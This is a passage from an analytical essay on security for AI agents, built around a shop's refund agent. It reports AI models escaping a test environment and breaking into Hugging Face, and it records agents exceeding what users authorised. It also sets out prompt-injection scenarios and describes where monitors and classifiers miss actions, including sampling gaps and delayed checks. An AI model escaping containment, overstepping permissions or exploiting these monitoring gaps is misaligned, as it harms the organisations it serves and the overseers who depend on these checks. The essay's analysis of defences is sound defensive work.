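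An organisation could still blur this distinction by giving good history a large positive weight in a score, since Rose and colleagues don't specify the weights. The firmer difference is that under zero trust, a good grade is never a reason to stop observing. Rose and colleagues want the organisation to keep reassessing trust during each session, and Google tested its most trusted devices most often.

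### What governments advised in 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply much of this thinking to AI agents, and they use a hypothetical procurement agent to explain why. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its work without checking it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, and can use the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

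The logs look legitimate, and checking identity and permissions again at each payment might not have helped much either, because the agent was using its own identity and had permission to approve payments. Narrower permissions would have helped, because the attacker would have gained far less from controlling the tool if the agent could prepare contracts but not approve payments.

The agencies therefore put great weight on limiting privileges. They advise organisations to give each agent only the privileges its task requires, to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and to let those credentials expire when the task is done. The agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call. A central policy decision point should verify identity and authorisation for each request, which is stricter than the "sometime recently"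 that Rose and colleagues allow. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

The agencies advise monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. Because a compromised agent can leave a plausible record, they recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare what the agent reports with the system's own logs. Agents should be unable to write to those logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. Even with these safeguards, the agencies still recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks, and they tell organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

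The agencies also recommend "graduated autonomy", as AWS does, and so accept part of the case for earned trust. But they keep human oversight in place as autonomy grows, and they call for continuous monitoring without exempting agents that have done well.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) kept to this position in a notice of 24 July, after a serious incident. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards on several models while testing their cyber capabilities. The models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software, and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. This fits the zero-trust assumption that a boundary will sometimes fail. The Directorate still encouraged organisations to adopt agents, starting with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance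 grow. It wanted them to monitor agents continuously and keep human approval for high-impact actions.

NIST has not yet worked out how its 2020 design should apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project that would draw on that design, but much of their draft consists of questions for industry. They ask how zero-trust principles can apply to an agent's authorisation, how to set minimum privileges when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

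Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a talk scheduled for November. The project was still collecting comments when NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) updated its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that people are lending agents their own passwords and giving them keys that stay valid for a long time. If an agent acts under a person's account, nobody can easily tell afterwards which of them did what. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, with narrow credentials that soon expire. The shop could then cut off the refund agent without locking out the manager, and a stolen key might be useless by the next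 morning.

### A valid request with a bad purpose

Verifying who sent a request does not show that the request makes sense. Suppose hidden instructions in the stranger's attachment cause the refund agent to return $45 for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition. The agent's key is genuine, its software is the approved version, the order exists, and the amount is typical. Both a criteria-based algorithm and a score-based one would allow the payment, and nothing in the agent's history would be a reason to refuse it.

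Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach, and that someone who can interact with a software agent might trick it into acting on their behalf, which is the confused deputy problem again. A reader commenting on the NIST post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

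How well verifying every request works depends on how the agent goes wrong. Fresh proof of identity works well against a stolen key, and a check for unmodified code should reveal many altered components. Neither addresses prompt injection, which can leave both the key and the code unchanged, or an unaltered agent that makes a mistake or pursues a goal of its own. Google could learn a lot about a laptop from its patches and encryption, but the equivalent records for an agent reveal little about what it has just read.

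The letter also comes from outside the setting zero trust was designed for. Rose and colleagues limit their principles to work within an organisation or with its partners, and exclude anonymous dealings with the public, though they think an organisation may be able to apply some policies to registered customers. The shop can require proof from its own agent and ask a registered customer to log in, but a login won't prove that the lamp was broken.

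Supporters can reply that verification limits the damage even when it misses a bad purpose, and that it was never meant to detect them all. A persuaded agent can misuse only the access it has. Fisher and Galluzzo describe two specifications that could make this access much narrower. Rich Authorization Requests let a system grant permission for a specific action. Transaction Tokens, still under development, would carry the original authority through a delegation chain so that each agent received only what its part of the task required. The refund agent might then have permission only to refund up to $45 to the card that paid for the lamp, so a hidden instruction could not make it send $5,000 to someone else.

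This answer works well for large thefts but poorly for small frauds, which could still add up. It also requires someone to know in advance what the task should involve, which is fairly easy for refunds but much harder for an agent asked to improve customer service.

Asking the agent to state its purpose adds only limited protection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend alarms for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. Such an alarm could catch an agent that said it was issuing a refund and then changed a customer's password. But it would miss an agent that had accepted the false story about the lamp, because that agent would say it was refunding a damaged lamp and then issue the refund.

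Booth and colleagues suggest giving the policy engine more useful evidence by tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from. For the $5,000 request, the engine would then have a record that the agent had just read a stranger's attachment. It could use that record to send the payment to a clerk, even if the agent had passed every other check.

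## The case for tiers set by consequence and exposure

Supporters of tiers set by consequence and exposure would count that record of what the agent has read among the main grounds for the decision, along with the size of the payment and whether the shop could undo it. The shop can learn all this without judging whether the agent is honest or careful. The same facts matter whether the agent is new or has worked for a year without a mistake.

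These tiers leave out the agent's character because prompt injection can turn a good agent bad mid-task. *Agents Rule of Two* (Meta, 2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all large language models. If that is right, a year of handling refunds well is little evidence of what the agent will do after reading a letter unlike any it has seen. Training the model to resist attacks, or adding a second model to spot hostile text, makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers easily bypassed a dozen such defences.

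A shop that took this view might sort the refund agent's actions as follows.

| Action | Before the agent reads a stranger's mail | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Runs unchecked | Runs unchecked |
| Refund $45 to the card that paid | Runs, and the accountant samples it later | A clerk approves it |
| Pay out $5,000 | A clerk approves it | A clerk reads the letter, then decides |
| Delete the payment logs | The system refuses | The system refuses |

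An agent can look up an order unsupervised because doing so moves no money, but deleting the logs would do too much harm to allow without supervision, whatever the agent has read. Exposure matters most for actions between these extremes, which are safe enough to run unsupervised only while no stranger has had a chance to influence them.

### Biba's low-water mark

In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation introduced the idea that a program should lose privileges because of what it has read. Bell and LaPadula had tried to stop secrets from reaching people without clearance, but Biba worried about bad data reaching more trusted programs. For example, a database of transport routes may be open to everyone, but military logistics programs depend on it, so somebody who corrupted it could do great damage without learning any secret.

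Biba gave every program and every file an integrity level. Under his low-water-mark rule, a running program that reads a file takes the lower of the two levels:

program's new level = min(program's old level, file's level)

The program may change files and call programs only if they are at or below its current level. Its level never rises again while it runs.

Biba proved that under this rule, information never reaches a file with a higher integrity level than the file it came from, however many programs handle it. Suppose one program reads a low-integrity file and writes a second file, which another program reads before writing a third. The first program drops to the level of the low-integrity file when it reads it, so it can write only at that level or below. The second program drops in the same way when it reads the second file, so the third file can't be at a higher level either.

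The rule lowers a program's integrity level just as far after the program reads a harmless low-integrity file as after it reads a hostile one, because the rule does not try to tell them apart. This makes it hard to evade by disguising a hostile file, but it also restricts programs that have read nothing harmful.

Two levels are enough for the refund agent. The shop's instructions and order database are high-integrity, customers' letters are low-integrity, and the payment service accepts requests only from a high-integrity agent. The agent starts at high integrity and drops to low when it opens a customer's letter. After that, it can't pay without a clerk's approval, even if the letter is a sincere complaint. When the case is closed, the shop has to restart the agent with nothing from the letter in its memory, or every later payment will also need the clerk's approval.

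### Labels for AI agents

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that applies similar rules to language-model agents. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it.

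Ordinary code then checks each tool call against two kinds of rule. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to take it. A message may go out only if every recipient has permission to read its contents. Calls to some tools need to satisfy only one of these rules.

An agent that simply followed these rules would lose most of its powers as soon as it read its first letter. FIDES postpones that by hiding untrusted text from the main model. It stores the text under a name, which the main model can pass to a tool without seeing the text itself. If the main model needs information about the text, a second model with no tools reads it, and the system can restrict that model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. An answer restricted this way can hardly contain an instruction, so the shop may decide to let it influence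 a payment. The main model can still read the whole text if it has to, but it then counts as exposed.

In the lamp case, the second model would read the letter and report whether the customer says the lamp was broken. The order database would supply the price and the card. A hidden instruction to send $5,000 elsewhere would never reach the model that orders payments. But if the customer lied about the lamp, the second model would still report "yes", which is enough to get the customer an undeserved $45.

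Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o and no rules in force, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules in force, none succeeded, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. But they had labelled as untrusted every type of data that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, so the labels were bound to cover the attacks. A shop using an agent would have to choose its labels without knowing where attackers will hide instructions.

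This left a large share of the legitimate work undone. These are the percentages of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Banking is the closest of these to the refund agent's work. FIDES completed about half the banking tasks, while an unrestricted agent completed nearly all. Many of the failures were by design, because the task was to follow instructions in a file and reading the file blocked the payment. A more capable model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 per cent by using the hidden text more skilfully, but that skill does not help when the task itself is to act on what a stranger wrote.

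Google DeepMind's CaMeL is stricter than FIDES. As Kolluri and colleagues explain, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return while the agent is working, whereas FIDES lets the agent read those results but then removes some of its powers. A CaMeL-style agent could forward every complaint to a colleague, but it could not read a complaint and then choose what to do. Kolluri and colleagues say designs like these reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent, although the banking scores above fall further.

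They also think the usual comparison is unfair. The ordinary agent scores well because the benchmark lets it act without asking anyone, while real products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person before most consequential actions. So they counted the approvals each agent needed. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed. Labels alone cut that to 32.4, and FIDES cut it to 18.8, with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, is told the rules in advance and plans around them. It completed 59.1 per cent of tasks with no approvals, against 24.3 per cent for the ordinary agent. Labels would therefore save work for a shop whose clerk now approves every payment, but a shop that has already taken the clerk off the job would have to bring the clerk back.

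Prudentia can also prompt a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a clerk who overlooks one bad line has then authorised everything the agent does because of that line. Kolluri and colleagues assume the person would catch an injection, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

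### The Rule of Two

Meta offers a simpler rule that needs no labels. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or some other reliable check. The refund agent needs all three because it reads strangers' letters, looks into customers' accounts and moves money. The shop could take one away, but an agent that read only mail from known senders would be useless to most customers, and one without account access could not find the order. The remaining option is to remove the agent's power to pay without supervision, so a clerk must approve payments, as under Biba's rule.

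Meta's rule is easy to apply before anyone builds the agent, but it is coarse. It treats a $45 refund and a $5,000 payment alike because both change things. Meta published no test results with the rule and warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

### The lowest tier in the chain

Agents increasingly pass work to one another, so the system has to decide whose tier applies. In *Agent security in the enterprise*, OpenAI (2026) tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential does not show what anyone has authorised. The minimum rule, which AWS includes in its design, gives an action the lowest tier in its delegation chain.

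Suppose the shop splits the refund work among three agents and uses AWS's tiers. A mail agent reads letters and is in T1, which allows only reading. A case agent in T3 decides what to do about each complaint. A payment agent in T4 has full access to the bank. The mail agent reads a letter with a hidden instruction and, as a result, reports that head office wants $5,000 sent to a supplier. The case agent believes the report and passes the order to the payment agent.

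If the system checks only the agent making the final call, the payment goes through because that agent is T4, which makes the payment agent a confused deputy. Under the minimum rule, the payment's tier is min(T1, T3, T4) = T1, so the system refuses it. The stranger gains nothing by going through more powerful agents. This is Biba's result applied to orders instead of files.

The rule stops honest refunds too, since they also begin with a letter. The shop therefore needs a step where a clerk can review the case and issue the order on her own authority, which starts a new chain. The system also has to record the chain reliably. If the case agent can present itself as the source of the order, the calculation leaves out T1 and the payment goes through as T3.

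How well the rule works depends on what the tiers measure. If the mail agent had earned T4 through a year of accurate summaries, the lowest tier in the chain would be T3, and the injected order would face only the checks for a trusted agent. The mail agent belongs in a low tier because the mail it reads can contain injected orders, even if its summaries are accurate.

### Claude Code's auto mode

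Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is the best-documented product that sorts actions in this way. By default it used to ask users before running a command or changing a file, and they approved 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the system that replaces most of those requests.

| What the agent does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reads or searches files, or does something the user's own narrow rules allow | It runs unchecked |
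| Edits files inside the project | It runs unchecked, and the user can review it through version control |
| Runs commands, contacts websites, uses outside tools, starts other agents or touches files elsewhere | A classifier allows or blocks it |
| Has three actions in a row blocked, or 20 in a session | It stops, and the user decides |

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to block an action and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about it more carefully and may allow it. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes what the agent has read so that a prompt injection cannot reach the classifier.

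Auto mode's classifier assesses the agent's actions and ignores the agent's account of itself, which fits this view well. But the classifier cannot detect whether the agent has just read a hostile web page. A separate program scans incoming material and attaches a warning if it looks suspicious, but the agent's permissions do not change. When an agent finishes work for another agent, the classifier reviews everything it did, but if something looks wrong, it only adds a warning. Auto mode is therefore based mainly on consequence, and its handling of exposure is much weaker than Biba's.

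Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the second stage can only release actions, it lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate. The 17 per cent figure represents about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

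In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. When one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve each action.

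Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of these commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Apollo Research, a British safety company, also attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, but Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent does not apply to ordinary use.

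Two other results in the same announcement deserve less weight. In auto mode, none of the 720 prompt injections tried against each of three Claude models succeeded, but the average success rate was only 0.09 per cent even with the permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Serious unintended harm appeared in 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of manually approved ones, but a safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

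*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much higher miss rate. It used deliberately ambiguous cases, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to a summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Much of the gap comes from file edits, which the test counted but auto mode never sends to its classifier. The test was harder than everyday work, so 81 per cent should not be read as a general miss rate, and neither should the earlier 17 per cent. The result does suggest that staying inside the project is a poor guide to whether an action is harmless.

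Anthropic has since relied more heavily on auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a configuration for health data. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets externally. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

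### When everything becomes low-integrity

Biba saw that the main drawback of his own rule was that a program can read something and thereby lose the ability to write to files it needs, which only a restart can restore. Stony Brook University researchers call this self-revocation, and note that it makes applications fail in ways their programmers never planned for. They propose blocking the read instead of the later write, so that the failure comes early. The refund agent would then be unable to open an attachment while it still had a payment to make.

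Language models make the problem worse. An ordinary program may use only one number from a file, but anything in a model's context might affect anything it writes, so the cautious course is to treat all its output as untrusted. The label also persists after the task, so an agent that saves notes about a letter and reads them the next morning starts the day at the low level. In a shop where all work begins with strangers' letters, the clerk would soon be approving nearly every refund again.

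Designers get around this by making exceptions. They let a yes-or-no answer through, let a clerk endorse a letter, or let an exposed agent refund small sums to the original card. These exceptions are sensible, but each is a decision to rely on untrusted material. Bell and LaPadula's exempt programs served the same purpose, and here too the system's security depends on how well people choose the exemptions.

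Integrity labels also don't protect against an agent that goes wrong on its own. Costa and colleagues assume that the model, the user and the tools' descriptions are trustworthy. An agent that misreads an order or pursues its own goal keeps its high integrity level as long as it has read nothing untrusted, and only limits based on the consequences of its actions restrain it.

### Harm from harmless steps

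Those limits usually apply to one action at a time, so, like a trust algorithm that ignores history, they could miss a thief who orders 300 refunds of $45 overnight. FIDES controls where data goes, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can watch an agent's sequence of actions may also infer information from its choices. If the agent sends one standard letter to customers marked as suspected fraudsters and another to everyone else, a customer who knows both letters can tell which list he is on, even though neither letter contains a secret.

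A system can respond by checking sequences of actions as well as single ones. Costa and colleagues say extending their design to do this would be straightforward, and auto mode already treats commands joined in one line as a single action. The shop could cap the day's refunds to any one card and send any refund that would exceed the cap to a clerk. This works only for combinations that somebody has thought of. A thief who spread the refunds over 300 cards would stay under that cap, so the shop would also need a limit on the day's total.

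## How much scrutiny people and machines can supply

Supporters of the three positions disagree about whether scrutiny is so scarce that an organisation has to ration it, and what a clean record proves about an agent's next action. They also disagree about whether lighter checks on an agent make attackers more likely to target it, and whether anyone would notice a compromised agent before it had done much damage.

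The case for earned trust depends largely on human attention being scarce. If a shop's clerk had unlimited time to check an agent's work, the shop would have no reason to check an agent with a good record less closely. Zero trust assumes that machines can check every request. Supporters of tiers based on consequence and exposure would have the clerk review only large payments and cases where the agent has read a letter from a stranger.

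### People who approve each action

If the refund agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, a clerk who spends one minute checking each one needs almost 17 hours. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A programmer who had to approve every command would face requests throughout that time.

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that this happened, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93 per cent of requests if that many were harmless. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's later experiment, in which paid testers blocked only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. That is a very poor result, even if testers care less about a project than its owner does.

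Psychologists have found the same weakness in visual searches. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find target objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

Reliable machines also make people less watchful. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers caught about 33 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. They had little trouble catching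 faults when watching the engine was their only task.

A clerk who approves refunds between other jobs, for an agent that is nearly always right, works under the conditions that produced worse results in both experiments. The percentages may not carry over, because reading a refund request differs from searching an image. But the clerk is likely to become less useful as the agent gets better, which is a problem for anyone who relies on approval as a permanent safeguard.

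### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions.

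Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. A turn is the time between Claude starting work and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.

These figures could reflect complacency, since experienced users let agents work without step-by-step approval in twice as many sessions. Anthropic favors the explanation that people change how they supervise, watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. A person who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one when the request appears.

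Results from Anthropic's staff somewhat support the second reading. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So less intervention doesn't necessarily lead to worse work. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the product was improving over the same months.

The reasons users interrupted, which Claude inferred from the sessions, are less encouraging, because most amount to ordinary steering, though some corrections may have prevented harm. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent of users' interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic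 also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without stepping in.

The study therefore supports a change in how people supervise, but it doesn't establish that the new method catches dangerous actions. To test that, Anthropic would have to compare how many harmful actions each group let through. Mistakes that a supervisor misses are also unusually easy to catch in software, because people can test code before they release it. The refund agent, by contrast, can send a payment before anyone can stop it.

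Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent in question and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the experiment with paid testers supports the same conclusion.

US officials disagreed about human oversight of AI agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October (MeriTalk, 2026). Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred continuously monitored tools with restricted privileges that do the work and report back. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said a human always has to be in the loop.

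Rojas and Phogat could both be right, because Rojas was describing what agencies can afford and Phogat was describing what they ought to do. An agency that followed Phogat's rule on Rojas's budget would have to run fewer agents, or its staff would end up approving requests without reading them. Much also depends on whether "in the loop" means approving each step or being able to stop the work.

An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests by requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The shop would see a smaller reduction, because one of the four tool calls in a refund moves money. It would need a further cut-off, such as the size of the payment.

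People currently seem to be less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws without supervision. Both figures are upper estimates because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

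Agents can also ask for attention themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when an agent is unsure what its user wants, but an agent following a thief's hidden instructions may have no doubts and so may not stop to ask.

### Models that check actions

A model can review far more actions than a person can, and it doesn't get bored. But each review takes computing power and time, and the reviewer may need to see private data. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reduces the computing power and time needed, and Anthropic lets routine file edits skip the classifier to avoid the delay.

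OpenAI has given the fullest description of how it checks its own agents. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), in March 2026 it had a model examine the tool use and reasoning of its internal coding agents and send suspicious cases to people. These audits took place after each session had ended, so they could not stop any of the agents' actions.

OpenAI monitored less of its research work. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in which the company was not running its monitors for this kind of misconduct. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI set the goal of monitoring the chain of thought, meaning the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in every workload where a model can use tools. By 29 October, when it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the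 company had nearly met this goal for its strongest models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It monitored most workloads for somewhat weaker models.

OpenAI can do this partly because it doesn't give every action the same scrutiny. Programs called activation probes, which take little compute, first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. If the probes raise a flag, a second model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that model also flags a problem, an investigating agent takes over. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network records before a person is alerted.

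The second model also receives a random 5 per cent of what the probes pass. If the probes miss a single harmful episode, the second model has a 1 in 20 chance of reviewing it. If they miss 20 separate episodes, the chance that it reviews at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for finding a recurring fault but poorly for catching a single theft. OpenAI appears to accept this, because it sends episodes from its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents directly to the second model, without using the probes first.

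Those closer checks still come late. They run at the end of each turn and when an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum gap of 30 minutes between checks. For the refund agent, a check every half hour could cut short a run of bad payments but would probably come too late to stop the first.

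OpenAI has not said what any of this costs, though it says it is investing "significantly more compute resources" in reading its models' reasoning. An investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives some idea of the cost of a thorough review. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and almost all the transcripts it read came from a single week. The total includes METR's own experiments, so it isn't a price per transcript, but few shops could spend that much to find out what an agent had done.

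Privacy restricts review by models as well as by people, though less severely. Anthropic could not inspect the data behind its autonomy study by hand, so it relied on Claude's classifications. A model that reviews the refund agent's reasoning would have to read customers' letters and account details, so the shop would have a second system to protect. The ordinary program that compares each payment with its order needs only a few figures, costs almost nothing to run and can finish before the shop sends the money.

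### Agents that check each other

Agents that work in teams can also check each other, though it is less certain that they will keep doing so. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this with a game in which four agents must give a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent starts with the puzzle for one part. In every round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to check a teammate by seeing and solving that teammate's puzzle, or volunteer the whole password. The right password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills an agent at random.

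Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a script whose errors Chen controlled. Chen also ran each model with no memory of earlier games to see how often it checked teammates it knew nothing about, and measured trust as a fall below that rate. The table gives the average total number of checks on teammates per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Scripted teammate always right | Scripted teammate wrong in the first game only |
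|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. A single error in the first game kept three of them checking more over the next ten games, while Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved as if it had no history with the teammate. Chen describes this as the general pattern, but Sonnet's average barely changed.

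Trust also returned more slowly than it formed. A clean record reduced checking within a few games, but most models that had seen an error were still checking more than usual when the 11 games ended. Two errors in a row lowered trust for longer than two errors with good games between them. After consecutive errors, Sonnet spent 57 per cent of its checks on the puzzle of the agent that had made them, against 24 per cent when the errors came in games 1 and 5. The factory rules would have moved a supplier to tightened inspection in both cases.

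Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never stopped checking, did worst. It survived 44 per cent of the games with a faulty teammate, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Rounds in which nobody volunteered caused 99 per cent of Gemini's deaths. Chen concludes that requiring maximum checking is not a safety policy.

That conclusion calls for some caution. Indecision caused most deaths for every model, including 68 per cent of GPT-5.1's, because the rules make delay lethal. By contrast, a late refund annoys a customer, but the shop can still pay it the next day. Flash is a smaller model and may have played badly for other reasons. The samples were small, with 5 to 10 runs in each condition, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. The faulty teammate never tried to win trust in order to abuse it.

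For the shop, the fall in checking matters more than the deaths. The capable models checked a reliable teammate less without being told to. If the shop has one agent review another and lets it decide how much to check, the reviewer may check less over time even if the shop's settings stay the same. The shop could use ordinary code to set how many cases the reviewer must examine. It could also start the reviewer on each case with no memory of earlier ones, since the models without memory kept checking at their original rate.

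### Which kinds of scrutiny are scarce

Human approval is scarce because reviewers have limited time and their attention fades when nearly every request is harmless. Hiring more reviewers adds time but doesn't stop their attention from fading. Organisations can use models to review more requests, but this takes more computing power, adds delay and widens access to private data.

Recording is much easier to supply. A gateway can log every call automatically, as completely for the 2,000th refund as for the first. OpenAI had kept its models' reasoning, so after the Hugging Face incident it could measure how often the models had probed forbidden systems during training. But records only help if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, weeks before the breach, and that the company failed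 to act on several such warnings.

The scarcity of human attention is therefore a good reason to move the clerk from routine $45 refunds to unusual cases and alarms, but not to stop logging those refunds or switch off the program that compares each one with its order.

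## What a clean record shows about future conduct

Moving the clerk away from routine refunds makes sense only if the agent's past refunds are good evidence of how it will handle future ones. Statisticians can calculate the strength of this evidence, which is modest even under conditions that favour the agent, and most of those conditions don't hold for AI agents.

### The limit set by n clean actions

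Suppose the refund agent has a fixed failure rate p, the chance that any one action goes wrong, and that the actions are independent, like throws of a die. The chance that n actions in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high the failure rate could plausibly be after a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

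p ≈ 3/n

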